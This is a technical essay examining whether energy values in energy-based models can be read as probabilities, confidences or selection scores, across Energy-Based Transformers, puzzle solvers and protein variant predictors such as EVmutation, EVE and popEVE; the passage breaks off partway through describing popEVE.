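The scale of the energies depends on the step size, α. Multiplying all energies by 100 makes every step 100 times longer, unless the designer also divides α by 100. Gladstone and colleagues observed that smaller step sizes produced larger gradients. They used step sizes between 5 and 500 for text and 30,000 for video. If two text models made identical predictions with step sizes of 5 and 500, an energy gap of 2 in the first could correspond to a gap of 0.02 in the second. Reading these gaps as log-odds with β = 1 would give odds of 7.4 to 1 and 1.02 to 1, which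 cannot both be right.

A small reimplementation, *EBT × spectral control*, shows the effect of a mismatch between scale and step size. Making the energy steeper at the start of training raised the loss to about 350, compared with 8.32 for random guessing. Adapting the step size to the steepness brought the loss down to about 5.7.

### Two valleys of unknown depth

Even for a single context, an EBT's energies are a weaker basis for comparing two attempts than EORM's, because an EBT's loss, unlike EORM's, never compares the energies of two candidates.

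Suppose that a candidate is a single number y and the right answer is 1. The energy has a valley at 1 and, because training was imperfect, another at −1:

- near 1, E = (y − 1)²
- near −1, E = (y + 1)² + c

With a step size of 0.25, a candidate that starts at 2 moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25. A candidate that starts at −2 moves to −1.5 and then to −1.25. The constant c doesn't affect either path because it doesn't change the slopes. The first candidate ends with an energy of 0.0625 and the second with 0.0625 + c. If c is 5, self-verification keeps the candidate near the right answer, and if c is −5, it keeps the candidate near the wrong answer. The loss from these two paths is the same for both values of c.

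The difference in height between the valleys equals the sum of the slopes along any route from one to the other, so c depends on the energy in the region between them. Training constrains the energy there in three ways. Some random starts fall in that region, and the loss is lower when the slopes there lead down towards 1. Gladstone and colleagues also add random noise to each step, which pushes candidates off the direct path into places that training would otherwise miss. Finally, neural networks tend to vary smoothly, so the slopes at one point influence those nearby. A few starts cover the whole region when the candidate is a single number, but most of the region stays unvisited when the candidate has 50,277 numbers.

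Self-verification is useful only where descents from different starting points still end at different answers. If training succeeded completely, they would all reach the same answer and there would be nothing to select. The loss penalises a descent that ends in the wrong minimum, and training responds by changing the energy gradient until the candidate leaves that minimum. Until then, the loss does not directly require the wrong minimum to have higher energy than the right one.

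Another weakness is that Gladstone and colleagues trained the self-verifying models with only two or three steps, because longer descents made training unstable. A two-step descent uses the gradient at the starting candidate and at the next one, but not at the final candidate, whose energy determines the selection. They partly correct this with a replay buffer, which reuses earlier predictions as starting points so that training also shapes the energy near the end of a descent. They also vary the step size and the number of steps at random, so training covers a wider range of paths.

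The added noise does not turn the energies into log-probabilities either. Over a long run, exact Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that combines descent with noise of a particular size, visits candidates with the frequencies given by the Gibbs distribution. An EBT takes only a few steps, and it is trained to make a good final prediction, not to match those frequencies.

### When the lowest energy matches no real answer

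Suppose a context is followed by −10 half the time and by 10 the other half. A model that predicts one number and minimises squared error does best by predicting 0. Descent training will therefore place the energy minimum at 0, and the Gibbs formula would assign 0 the highest probability, although it never occurs.

Gladstone and colleagues saw this in small experiments on generating images from captions. Hundreds of different pictures fit a caption such as "giraffe with a long neck", and the EBTs often produced blurred images. They think training merged the valleys of the separate pictures into one valley around their average. The general cause, as Gladstone, Ji and Du (2026) explain in *Explorative Modeling*, is that a model that learns to reconstruct many valid targets from the same input does best by predicting their mean. The language models avoid this particular problem because their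 candidates are sets of probabilities. If "fox" and "dog" are equally likely, a candidate that gives each 50% is correct.

Maximum likelihood training would instead lower the energies at −10 and 10 in the example and raise the energy at 0. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) explains that the likelihood gradient lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model. This method compares energy values directly, but it requires samples from the model, which are hard to obtain.

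Later descriptions of EBTs sometimes blur the distinction between likelihood training and descent training. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) describes the EBT energy as trained to be low for compatible candidates and high for others. That description fits likelihood training better than descent training, which only requires the energy's slopes to lead to good predictions. The first abstract of the EBT paper described energy as "unnormalized probability", but the abstract of the 2026 conference version omits that phrase.

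### How much selection improves predictions

All the evidence on self-verification in language is measured in perplexity, which reflects how much probability a model gives to the true next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over ten tokens, one of which is right, so lower is better. If perplexity falls by 10%, the true token typically gets about 11% more probability. Gladstone and colleagues chose perplexity because their models were too small to answer many benchmark questions correctly. Their results therefore don't show whether choosing the lowest energy leads to more correct answers.

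In the main result, choosing the best of five predictions instead of making only one improved perplexity by 4–8% early in training and by 10–14% later. Gladstone and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with the amount of training data, and they extrapolate it to the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. But they report in an appendix that the trend appeared only on Dyck Languages, a test of closing nested brackets in the right order, and not on the other benchmarks. They suggest that perplexity may not respond evenly to improvements. They may be right, but one bracket-matching test is too little evidence for extrapolating to several hundred times more data.

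They used the same test to find out which parts of the training matter. The table shows the percentage improvement in perplexity with each technique left out in turn.

| Training | Longer descent alone | Longer descent and selection | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 7.19 | 18.7 | 11.5 |
| No replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 | 3.0 |
| No noise | 17.2 | 17.0 | −0.2 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 | 9.7 |
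| Fixed step size | −1.47 | 0.19 | 1.7 |

Much of the gain from selection makes up for the harm that noise does to a single attempt, so it supports self-verification less strongly than its size suggests. With all the techniques, selection raised the improvement from 7.19% to 18.7%. Without noise, a single longer descent achieved 17.2%. The best result with selection is only 1.5 points higher and requires several descents.

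Selection did not help in the row without noise, which also fits the argument about valleys. Training that follows only direct paths leaves the depths of separate valleys poorly determined. Another possible explanation is that noise makes the attempts more varied, which gives selection more to gain even if the energy ranks them no more accurately. Measuring how often the lowest-energy attempt was the best of its group would separate the two explanations.

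A fair test would also include a simple alternative, as majority voting was for EORM. Here one can average the attempts, since each is a set of probabilities. Suppose two attempts assign the correct token probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. Over many such cases, picking one at random gives a perplexity of 5.8, averaging them gives 5.0, and always picking the better one gives 3.3. Averaging never does worse than random picking on this measure, and it doesn't use the energy. Gladstone and colleagues compared selection with a single prediction, so averaging might have produced part of the same improvement.

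The widely quoted 29% improvement combines the effects of longer descent and selection on four benchmarks. The ordinary Transformer in that comparison improved by 0%, because it makes one pass for each token and cannot use more computation on the same token. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that training an EBT with two descent steps takes 6.66 times the computation of training an ordinary Transformer of the same size. According to *Transformers Energized*, a summary of the paper in the newsletter The Batch, EBTs needed about ten times as much computation to reach the same perplexity, though they improved slightly faster as computation increased. The same amount of computation could have been used to train a larger ordinary Transformer.

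The EBTs in the scaling experiments had up to 800 million parameters, but the models used to test self-verification were much smaller, and tiny by the standards of current language models. The appendix text gives their size as "xxs" (6 million parameters, not counting the layer that encodes tokens), while its settings table lists "Small" (49 million).

### The model's own errors

Choosing the lowest-energy attempt from a larger set creates more chances to pick a bad one, as happened with some rerankers. Gladstone and colleagues tested this by comparing the best of ten attempts with the best of two on held-out text from the training corpus. Early in training, ten attempts were hardly better than two and sometimes worse. The researchers suspect that the model had found poor predictions with low energy. Later in training, ten attempts beat two by a growing margin, and the researchers conclude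 that EBTs become more robust to such errors.

This is good evidence that the energy became more reliable for selecting candidates during training, because selection that often favored bad candidates would have produced worse results as the pool grew. But ten candidates is a small pool compared with the 256 solutions that EORM chose from, and errors that occur once in a hundred attempts would rarely appear in it. The text also came from the same source as the training data, where training had constrained the energy most. Gladstone and colleagues found larger gains on less familiar data across five datasets, but those gains came from selection and longer descent combined, so they don't show whether selection was equally reliable there.

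### Higher energy for harder words

To show that the energy captures uncertainty, Gladstone and colleagues plot it for the tokens of two example sentences. Tokens such as "the", "but" and the full stop have low energies. Harder tokens, such as "quick", "brown", "research" and "problem", have higher energies that also take longer to settle during the descent. In a video, the energy is high while the scene is nearly empty, falls when someone places a blue garment in view and rises again when the garment is gone. Nobody trained the models specifically to do this, and Gladstone and colleagues take it as a sign that the models learned which items are hard to predict.

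Each token in a sentence has a different context, the words before it, as does each frame of a video. The loss doesn't fix the energy offset of each context, so it doesn't require the energy to be higher for "quick" than for "the". The pattern may still be real, as it was for the reward levels in *Poolwise*. Random starting candidates look much alike in every context, and a smooth network might give them similar energies. The final energy would then mostly reflect how far the energy fell during the descent, which an offset doesn't affect.

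It is less clear what the fall in energy measures. When steps are small, each one lowers the energy by roughly the square of the distance moved, divided by the step size, so a large fall mostly means that the candidate moved far. For an easy token, the candidate has to move from random probabilities to near certainty, while for a hard one it can stay more spread out. In that case, the energy would add no information to the final probabilities, which an ordinary language model produces without any descent. To be useful for text, the energy would have to predict errors that the probabilities miss.

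For video there are no such probabilities, so a reliable energy would be more valuable. But the loss doesn't require the energy to reflect uncertainty at all. The best single prediction is 0 both in the context followed by −10 or 10 and in one always followed by 0, and the energy E = y² leads to it equally well in both. A model could therefore minimise its loss while assigning identical energies to a certain outcome and to a coin toss. The video models used a loss that grows roughly in proportion to large errors rather than to their square, but 0 is still a best prediction in both contexts.

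The video example also doesn't show whether the energy responds to predictability or to how much of the frame an object fills, since both change when the garment appears. An energy that fell whenever a large object was in view would produce the same curve. Testing motionless, empty scenes and busy, unpredictable ones would distinguish the two explanations.

In an appendix, Gladstone and colleagues compare a text sequence that the model had probably seen in training with a random one. The random sequence has higher energies, and they conclude that EBTs learn to "know what they don't know". Two sequences are too few for that conclusion. The sequences may differ in word length, punctuation and many other respects, and random text is hard for any language model to predict.

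The discussion section states that energies "correlate strongly" with difficulty, but the paper reports no correlation coefficient or calibration measure, even in the appendices. The necessary test is to collect the energies and prediction errors for many thousands of tokens or frames and check whether higher energies go with larger errors. Repeating the test with the fall in energy, or the disagreement between several attempts, in place of the energy itself would show how much the result depends on the offsets. Even a strong correlation would support only a ranking from easy to hard, not a calibrated confidence.

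### Later models trained by descent

Rudraraju's blog post *Energy-Based Transformers* reported that no independent laboratory had replicated the scaling claims by May 2026. In October, *OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provided evidence from a related design. Its largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, was trained on the DCLM corpus and averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tests, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Transformer with the same number of layers. This is useful independent support for descent training, and it includes accuracy as well as perplexity.

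The work of Pu and colleagues provides little evidence about the energy values, however. Their model starts with a random internal state, moves it one step in the direction that lowers the energy, and passes it to an ordinary output layer, which gives the token probabilities. Because there is only one step, training uses the slope of the energy at the random start but not the energy of the state that produces the prediction. They write that favourable tokens correspond to lower energies, but their energy scores the internal state, not the tokens, and they don't report selecting by lowest energy.

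*NRGPT* (2025) criticises EBTs on other grounds. A text EBT processes each position twice, once as context and once as a prediction, and needs carefully designed masks to keep predictions from using later words. *NRGPT* proposes a simpler way to build the energy that avoids this complication but doesn't establish what the energy values mean. In *EBT-Policy*, Davies, Huang and colleagues (2025) use EBTs to control robots and again present the energy as a guide to uncertainty. The meaning of the values matters more in robotics, because a robot might act or hold back based on an energy level that training didn't constrain.

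*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, addresses the problem of unvisited regions. Training on a single path, they write, "only supervises the energy along a limited region", so they run several descents in parallel and train on the one that comes closest to a valid solution. Over time, the training covers more of the landscape. They also add a loss that rewards correct predictions for coming to rest and penalises wrong ones for doing so. Coming to rest is thus trained to indicate a correct prediction, but the new loss depends on how far the state still moves, not on how low its energy is.

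Another option is to train the energy values directly. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes an earlier method, IRED, that supervises energies as well as gradients. If a loss requires the right answer to have a lower energy than wrong answers to the same problem, the depths of separate valleys no longer depend only on the paths between them. Self-verification would then be better justified, but energies still wouldn't be comparable between problems, because each problem would have its own free offset.

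## Energy as a stopping and selection signal in puzzle solvers

Puzzles are a good test of whether a solver's lowest-energy answer is right, because a short program can check, for example, whether a finished Sudoku follows the rules. If that answer is wrong, the same program can show whether one of the solver's other attempts was correct.

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a solver called IREM. It assigns an energy to each pair of problem and proposed answer, adjusts the answer to lower that energy, and stops when the energy no longer changes. As with the later EBTs, the training loss depended only on the final answer, and the paper notes that this does not guarantee a smooth energy landscape.

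Two years later, Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024) presented IRED in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*. IRED descends through ten energy landscapes, from smooth to sharp. The researchers trained the slopes to lead from a noisy answer back to the correct one, but pointed out that this need not give the correct answer the lowest energy overall. They therefore added a loss that compares the correct answer's energy with that of a corrupted copy. With this loss, success at choosing the next move on a shortest path rose from 88.6% to 92.6%. On Sudokus with fewer given numbers than those in training, IRED solved only 62.1%. In some failures an invalid board had lower energy than the correct one, so a longer descent cannot fix those failures.

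### Three uses of one energy

The Energy-Based Reasoner (EBR) of Chen and colleagues descends on a hidden state instead of on the answer. For Sudoku, the state has 256 numbers for each cell, and a separate output layer converts them into digits. The model uses the energy of this state in three ways:

- Refinement: starting from random noise, each step adds a little more noise, moves the state against the energy gradient and rescales it to a fixed size.
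- Stopping: after each block of 21 steps, the run ends if the gradient is smaller than a threshold. In the main Sudoku test the threshold is 0.2 and a run lasts at most 64 blocks.
- Selection: after several runs from different random starts, the model returns the answer from the run with the lowest energy.

Refinement requires that steps which lower the energy lead towards correct answers. Stopping requires the energy gradient to be near zero at correct answers and large elsewhere. Selection requires correct answers to have lower energy than wrong answers to the same puzzle. None of these uses requires energies to be comparable between puzzles.

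Training targets the first two requirements directly. One part of the loss penalises wrong digits in the last seven states of a block. The other part, the convergence loss, turns the state's recent movement into a score:

p = σ((δ − r) / κ)

Here r is the average relative change of the state over the last steps, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. For Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05, so a state that changes by 10% per step gets a score of 0.95, and one that changes by 40% gets 0.05. The loss pushes the score towards 1 if the answer is correct and towards 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore adds 3.05 to the loss when its state has nearly settled, at 10% per step, but only 0.05 when the state is still changing by 40%.

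Removing the convergence loss cut single-run accuracy on Sudoku from 98.96% to 45.32%. Replacing the energy descent with an ordinary learned update cut it to 60.05%. These results show that the training method works, but not what an energy value means. As with EBTs, the loss depends on the energy only through its gradient. Training includes no counterpart to IRED's extra loss, so selection relies on differences in how low the energy gets, which training shapes only indirectly.

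### What exploration adds to the landscape

Chen and colleagues' exploration-based training usually follows two runs per puzzle. After each block, it trains on the run whose answer is closer to the target. The other run continues from where it is and can be chosen after a later block. Over four blocks, the method can therefore compare eight states but train on only four.

When a puzzle has several solutions, a second matching step compares the chosen run with the known solutions and uses the closest one as that run's target. To keep all the runs from converging on the same solution, a solution assigned to one run becomes unavailable to the others until training has used 75% of that puzzle's solutions.

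The effect was largest on N-Queens, where the solver must complete a chessboard so that no queen attacks another. On 8×8 boards, one-run accuracy was 65.4% without exploration, 72.2% with two parallel runs and 100% once the targets could vary too. The share of distinct solutions found in 20 runs rose from 75.9% to 97.9%. With a single fixed target, the loss penalizes every other valid board and pushes the state away from it. Flexible targets allow each solution to have its own low-energy region, which avoids the kind of merging that blurred the EBT images.

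Exploration thus helps create more valleys at correct answers, but it does not control how deep they are relative to valleys at wrong answers. It may also leave some wrong valleys uncorrected for a while, because a run stuck in one receives no training while its partner is doing better. On Sudoku, where each puzzle has one solution, exploration raised one-run accuracy only from 98.96% to 99.36%. It brought no gain on mazes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to having only 1,000 training mazes.

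### How often the lowest energy is right

The table shows the main results, averaged over three trained models for each task.

| Puzzle | One run | Lowest energy of several runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 99.4% | 99.9% (5 runs) |
| Maze-Hard, labelled route | 87.4% | 88.3% (5 runs) |
| Maze-Hard, any shortest route | 94.1% | 94.8% (5 runs) |
| N-Queens, 8×8 | 100% | 100% (20 runs) |
| N-Queens, 10×10 | 99.5% | 99.99% (20 runs) |
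| Graph colouring | No conflicts | No conflicts (20 runs) |

Sudoku-Extreme has 422,786 test puzzles, and an answer counts only if all 81 cells are correct. Choosing the lowest-energy answer from five runs reduced failures from about 2,500 to about 420. Chen and colleagues compared this method with an oracle, a selector that looks up the true solution and succeeds whenever any run found it. Choosing by lowest energy did nearly as well as the oracle, and it yielded correct answers more often than choosing the run that had settled most, judged by its gradient. So on these puzzles the energy level contains information that the gradient does not.

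This result is much better evidence for self-verification than the perplexity results for EBTs, since it is based on counts of correct answers. It still lacks a comparison with a majority vote over the same runs. In practice, nobody needs an energy to choose between finished Sudokus, because checking the rules takes little compute and is always accurate. The result matters as a test of whether such an energy could be useful where no checker exists.

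The 10×10 N-Queens results also support using energy to select among runs. About 32 of the 6,513 test boards failed with one run, and on average fewer than one failed with 20 runs. Selection could not improve the other N-Queens and colouring results, because a single run was already perfect. In the colouring task, the solver gives each point of a small network one of three colours so that linked points have different colours.

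N-Queens is a weaker test of whether the energy captures the rules. The 8×8 puzzle has only 92 complete solutions. Chen and colleagues used an existing dataset, in which all 5,148 training and test boards are complete solutions with five to seven queens removed. The partial boards in the test were new, but the model had probably seen nearly all the complete solutions in training. Low energy could therefore just as easily indicate a solution seen in training as a board where no queen attacks another.

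### Why one maze in nine still fails

On Maze-Hard, the solver has to find a shortest route through a 30×30 maze. The lowest-energy answer among five runs differed from the labelled route in 11.7% of mazes, but more than half of these answers were also shortest routes. Many mazes have several shortest routes, and the benchmark accepts only one, chosen by a fixed order of directions. When Chen and colleagues accepted any shortest route, the failure rate fell to 5.2%.

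The strict labels also affect training, because the convergence loss counts an equally short alternative route as wrong and so trains the solver to keep moving after finding one. On this benchmark, a settled state is therefore meant to signal that the route matches the label, not just that it is a shortest route.

The remaining failures could have two causes. The solver may never have found a shortest route in its five runs, or it may have found one and given a worse route lower energy. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates such causes with oracle@K, the share of tasks for which at least one of K candidates is correct. The gap between oracle@K and 100% measures failure to generate a correct answer, and the gap between oracle@K and the accuracy of the selected answers measures failure to verify.

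Chen and colleagues report the oracle's accuracy for Sudoku but not for mazes. The solver returned a shortest route in 94.8% of mazes, so the share in which at least one of the five runs found one could be anywhere from 94.8% to 100%. Extra runs may have helped only a little because the five runs repeated the same mistake, or because they varied but the energy ranked them badly.

*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) describes a related solver that makes 100 noisy runs and selects among them with a learned score instead of an energy. On Maze-Hard, the labelled route was among the 100 runs for 95.7% of mazes, but according to Chen and colleagues' comparison the selected answer matched it for only 86.7%. The solver therefore failed to generate the labelled route for 4.3% of mazes, and generated it but failed to select it for another 9.0%. Part of that 9.0% is probably again due to equally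 short routes. On Sudoku, which has no such ambiguity, the correct solution was among the runs for 99.06% of puzzles and was selected for 98.75%.

An EBR's energy can rank routes wrongly. Chen and colleagues observed that an early version preferred detours. The energy is a sum of one contribution per cell, and in that version the cells on the route had negative contributions. If each contributed −0.1, a route of 111 cells would total −11.1 and a detour of 121 cells would total −12.1, so the detour would have the lower energy. Chen and colleagues corrected this by allowing only non-negative contributions. They could recognise the problem because they knew that the shorter route was better. In a task without a known rule, the same bias could be mistaken for a sensible preference.

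### Settled runs and moving ones

One of the paper's figures plots the energy, the gradient and the movement of the state during descent on Sudoku, with separate curves for runs that ended in correct and incorrect answers. The correct runs reach low energy and almost stop changing, while the incorrect runs stay at higher energy, with larger gradients, and keep changing.

The convergence loss trained the difference in movement, so this difference shows that the training worked on new puzzles from the same source. The difference in energy is partly a consequence, since a state that is still descending has higher energy than its local minimum. The curves also combine runs from different puzzles. Wrong runs come mostly from hard puzzles, and if the model gives those puzzles a higher energy offset, the curves would separate even if energy did not distinguish correct from incorrect runs of the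 same puzzle. The comparison with the oracle is better evidence for selection because it ranks runs of the same puzzle.

The pattern makes early stopping very effective. The table gives results for different gradient thresholds on Sudoku.

| Gradient threshold | Average blocks | Correct, one run | Correct, lowest energy of 8 | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 64 | 99.41% | 99.92% | 1× |
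| 0.2 | 5.6 | 99.41% | 99.92% | 10.8× |
| 1 | 3.5 | 99.41% | 99.88% | 17.4× |
| 5 | 2.1 | 74.22% | 95.66% | 29.7× |

Chen and colleagues' project page reports a 10.9-fold saving at a threshold of 0.2. Thresholds between 0.1 and 1 preserve one-run accuracy, so the exact value matters little on this benchmark. At a threshold of 5, many runs stop before finding the answer, and accuracy varies widely between trained models.

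A small gradient means that continuing would change little, which is a good reason to stop but not proof that the answer is correct. The gradient is zero at every minimum, including those at wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that runs can settle there. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that some runs of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier Sudoku solver without a learned energy, also settled on a wrong board and never left it. On very easy puzzles, the solver sometimes found the right answer and then moved away from it. It had been trained only on hard puzzles, and adding partly solved ones to the training data removed this problem.

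Whether settling indicates a correct answer therefore depends on the training. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Equilibrium Reasoners* by comparing ways to choose among many runs. For a solver with standard training, picking the most settled run could do worse than a majority vote. After they added random starts and noise to the training, picking the most settled run did as well or better. They call convergence a learned proxy for correctness rather than a certificate of it.

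### A threshold that holds across puzzles

The EBR loss gives no basis for accepting a single answer by a fixed threshold, such as energy below −40, because it leaves each puzzle with its own free offset, as the EBT loss does for each text. In mazes, the design also makes cells on the route contribute more energy than open cells, so a correct long route in one maze may well have higher energy than a wrong short route in another.

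The gradient is a better candidate because adding a constant to the energy does not change it. Its scale is also less arbitrary within one model, since the step size and the size of the state stay within fixed limits. Chen and colleagues also used the threshold of 0.2 for N-Queens and graph colouring, although runs there last at most three or four blocks anyway. But they tested it as a way to save computation and do not report how often a run that meets it is wrong, which one would need to know to decide whether to trust an answer.

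Measuring that requires a sample of labelled puzzles not used in training. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes two general methods for setting a threshold from such a sample. Learn-then-Test keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with a stated level of confidence, and conformal risk control limits the expected error. Either method could use the energy, the gradient or a combination.

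A strict limit on the error rate requires a large sample. If a threshold fixed in advance accepts 1,000 answers and all are correct, the true error rate among accepted answers could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted answers without an error. Sudoku-Extreme has more than enough puzzles for this, but Maze-Hard has only 1,000 test mazes. The result would also apply only to puzzles like those in the sample. IRED's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 62.1% on Sudokus with fewer given numbers, so a threshold set on easy boards would need a new check on hard ones.

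*Conformal Thinking* (2026), which works with language models, adds a second threshold that stops a run early when the problem looks too hard to solve within the available steps. An EBR would benefit from a similar threshold, because the runs that never settle are the ones that use all 64 blocks. This threshold would need its own error limit, since some slow runs eventually reach the right answer.

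## Energy gaps in protein variant prediction, within and across proteins

Energy gaps are unaffected by the offsets that rule out a single energy threshold for all puzzles. Medical genetics is a hard test of whether this makes gaps safe to compare between inputs.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. A missense variant is a change in DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Everyone carries thousands of these variants, and most are harmless. When a child has a severe disorder of unknown cause, a geneticist may have to find the one responsible variant among all the child's proteins. This requires comparing variants from different proteins, so ranking the variants of each protein separately is not enough.

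### A gap without the partition function

*Mutation effects predicted from sequence co-variation* (Hopf, Ingraham and colleagues, 2017) presents EVmutation, a method first described in *Quantification of the effect of mutations using a global probability model* (2015). EVmutation builds a separate energy-based model for each protein family, a set of related proteins from many species. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a sequence unlike any in the family probably works badly.

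The model is a Potts model, a type that physicists first used for interacting particles:

P(s) = exp(−E(s)) / Z

E(s) = −Σ hᵢ(sᵢ) − Σ Jᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here s is a sequence and sᵢ is the amino acid at position i. The site term hᵢ measures how well that amino acid suits its position, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how well the amino acids at positions i and j go together. Z sums over every sequence of the same length, so for a sequence of 100 amino acids it has 20^100 terms, or about 10^130.

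The gap between a variant and the normal sequence is

ΔE = E(variant) − E(normal) = log [P(normal) / P(variant)]

Z cancels exactly, as it does when we compare two answers to the same question. *Efficient generative modeling of protein sequences using simple autoregressive models* uses the sign above, under which a positive gap predicts harm. Hopf and colleagues use the opposite sign, so higher energy is better.

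Most of the energy cancels as well. A protein of 100 amino acids has 100 site terms and 4,950 couplings, and replacing one amino acid affects only one site term and 99 couplings. Suppose that just three of these change noticeably:

- The site term falls from 1.2 to 0.4, which raises the energy by 0.8.
- The coupling with position 20 falls from 0.9 to −0.6, which raises it by 1.5.
- The coupling with position 57 rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which lowers it by 0.3.

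The gap is 2.0, so under the model the normal sequence is 7.4 times as probable as the variant, whatever the value of Z. In a related protein with a different amino acid at position 20, the same replacement might raise that coupling from −0.1 to 0.8. The gap would then be 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.4, and the variant would be about 1.5 times as probable as the normal sequence.

Training also has to avoid computing Z, so Hopf and colleagues train the model to predict the amino acid at each position from all the others, which requires a sum over only 20 options at a time. Like cross-entropy, this loss, known as a pseudo-likelihood, relates gaps to frequencies, here the frequencies of sequences in the family. A gap of 2 therefore gives the odds of finding one sequence in the family instead of the other, not the odds of disease.

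### How well gaps match experiments

To test such predictions, researchers make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works. In a 2015 paper, Hopf and colleagues compared energy gaps with measurements for 13 proteins. The correlation was 0.61 for 34,745 single and double mutations of a yeast protein, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.68 for 1,685 mutations of a bacterial enzyme. Repeated runs of some of these experiments correlate at only about 0.7, which limits how well any prediction can do.

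The couplings account for part of this success. For 47 mutations of a small human protein domain, the gaps had a correlation of 0.72 with melting temperature. A model with only site terms reached 0.57 and missed several mutations that make the protein less stable.

The 2017 tests covered 34 sets of measurements from 21 proteins and one RNA gene. Riesselman's *Predicting the effects of mutations with deep generative models* reports rank correlations between 0.4 and 0.7 for the large experiments, except one on the cancer gene BRCA1, where the correlation was only 0.2. Agreement was better when the experiment measured something close to an essential function of the protein.

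These results justify using the gaps to rank variants within a protein, with some mistakes, but not treating a gap of a given size as a fixed amount of harm. For example, in beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics, the correlation between the gaps and bacterial growth was 0.15 at a low dose of ampicillin and 0.68 at a high dose. The energies were the same at both doses, but many mutations that looked harmless at the low dose were damaging at the high one.

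### Why equal gaps are not equally serious

Hopf and colleagues state that energy gaps are "not directly comparable between different proteins". One reason is that the scale of the energies can differ between models. Each family's model has between 10^5 and 10^7 parameters, but even the largest families have only 100 to 100,000 sequences, so training penalises large parameters to prevent overfitting. With fewer sequences, the penalty has more influence and shrinks the parameters more, which also shrinks the energy gaps. The penalty on couplings also increases with protein length. Two proteins under the same evolutionary pressure can therefore have energy gaps of different sizes.

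The choice of sequences also matters. A family of close relatives shows less variation than one that spans distant species, and Hopf and colleagues had to adjust how similar sequences must be for inclusion from protein to protein. *Forecasting viral antigenic evolution from phylogenetic trees* mentions criticism that uneven sampling can bias such models. Hopf and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to sequences with many near-duplicates.

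Even with unlimited data, a gap would not measure the severity of a disease. *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics* (Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues, 2025) explains that losing the function of one protein may cause modest problems late in life, while losing another may kill a child. Evolution tends to conserve vital proteins more strictly, so the sequences contain some information about a protein's importance, but the gaps mix that information with the effects of scale and sampling.

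### Repairs that use only the protein's own scores

Consider two invented proteins, each with a variant whose gap is 8. The table shows how three methods could score these variants.

| | Protein A | Protein B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gap | 8 | 8 |
| Rescaled gap (1 is neutral, 0 is strongly harmful) | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Probability of belonging to the protein's harmful group | 99.5% | 1.8% |
| Log-odds that people carry such a variant | −2.2 | −5.3 |

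The second row uses the correction from Hopf and colleagues' first account. For each protein, they average the gaps of the 5% of single mutations predicted to be most harmful, divide each gap by this average and subtract the result from 1. If the average is 12 for protein A and 18 for protein B, the two variants score 0.33 and 0.56. This corrects a difference in scale, but it also gives the worst mutations of every protein a score near zero, even if people can live without that protein.

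EVE, by Frazer, Notin and colleagues (2021), replaces the Potts model with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that describes each sequence by a short list of hidden numbers and uses them to predict the amino acid at every position. This model has no partition function over whole sequences, but a sequence's probability is still hard to compute because it is a sum over all values of the hidden numbers. EVE therefore uses a lower bound on the log-probability. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* estimated this bound from 20,000 random samples for each sequence.

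The gap is then the difference between two bounds, and the cancellation is no longer exact. The errors cancel completely only if both bounds are too low by the same amount. If one is 3 units too low and the other 5, the gap is wrong by 2.

*GOLF*, a paper on variants of the protein myocilin, describes how EVE then fits two overlapping bell curves to the gaps and labels the two groups benign and pathogenic. EVE also gives each variant an uncertainty score. In the table's third row, protein A has equal-sized groups centred on gaps of 3 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. Protein B's groups are centred on 6 and 14, each with a standard deviation of 2. A gap of 8 therefore almost certainly belongs to the pathogenic group in protein A but to the benign group in protein B.

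EVE needs no disease labels for training, so it can score variants that doctors have never seen. Frazer and colleagues scored more than 36 million variants in 3,219 disease genes and provided evidence on over 256,000 whose significance was unknown. They found that EVE predicted disease at least as well as large laboratory experiments did.

That strongly supports sorting variants within genes that doctors already connect with disease. But placing a variant in the harmful group means only that it probably disrupts its protein. Almost any protein has variants that disrupt it, so the grouping gives no reason to think that disruptive variants in different proteins are equally serious.

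### What popEVE adds

popEVE, the model that Orenbuch and colleagues introduce, relates every protein's scores to one outcome with the same meaning for all of them: whether anyone in a large group of people carries the variant. It works in four steps:

1. It scores every possible replacement of one amino acid in a protein, once with EVE and once with ESM-1v, a language model trained on protein sequences.
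2. It labels each replacement "seen" if at least one participant in UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people, carries it, and "not seen" otherwise. Another version uses a collection called gnomAD.
3. For each protein and each of the two scores, it fits a smooth curve f that predicts the label: P(seen) = σ(f(score)), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model.
4. It averages the values of the two curves.

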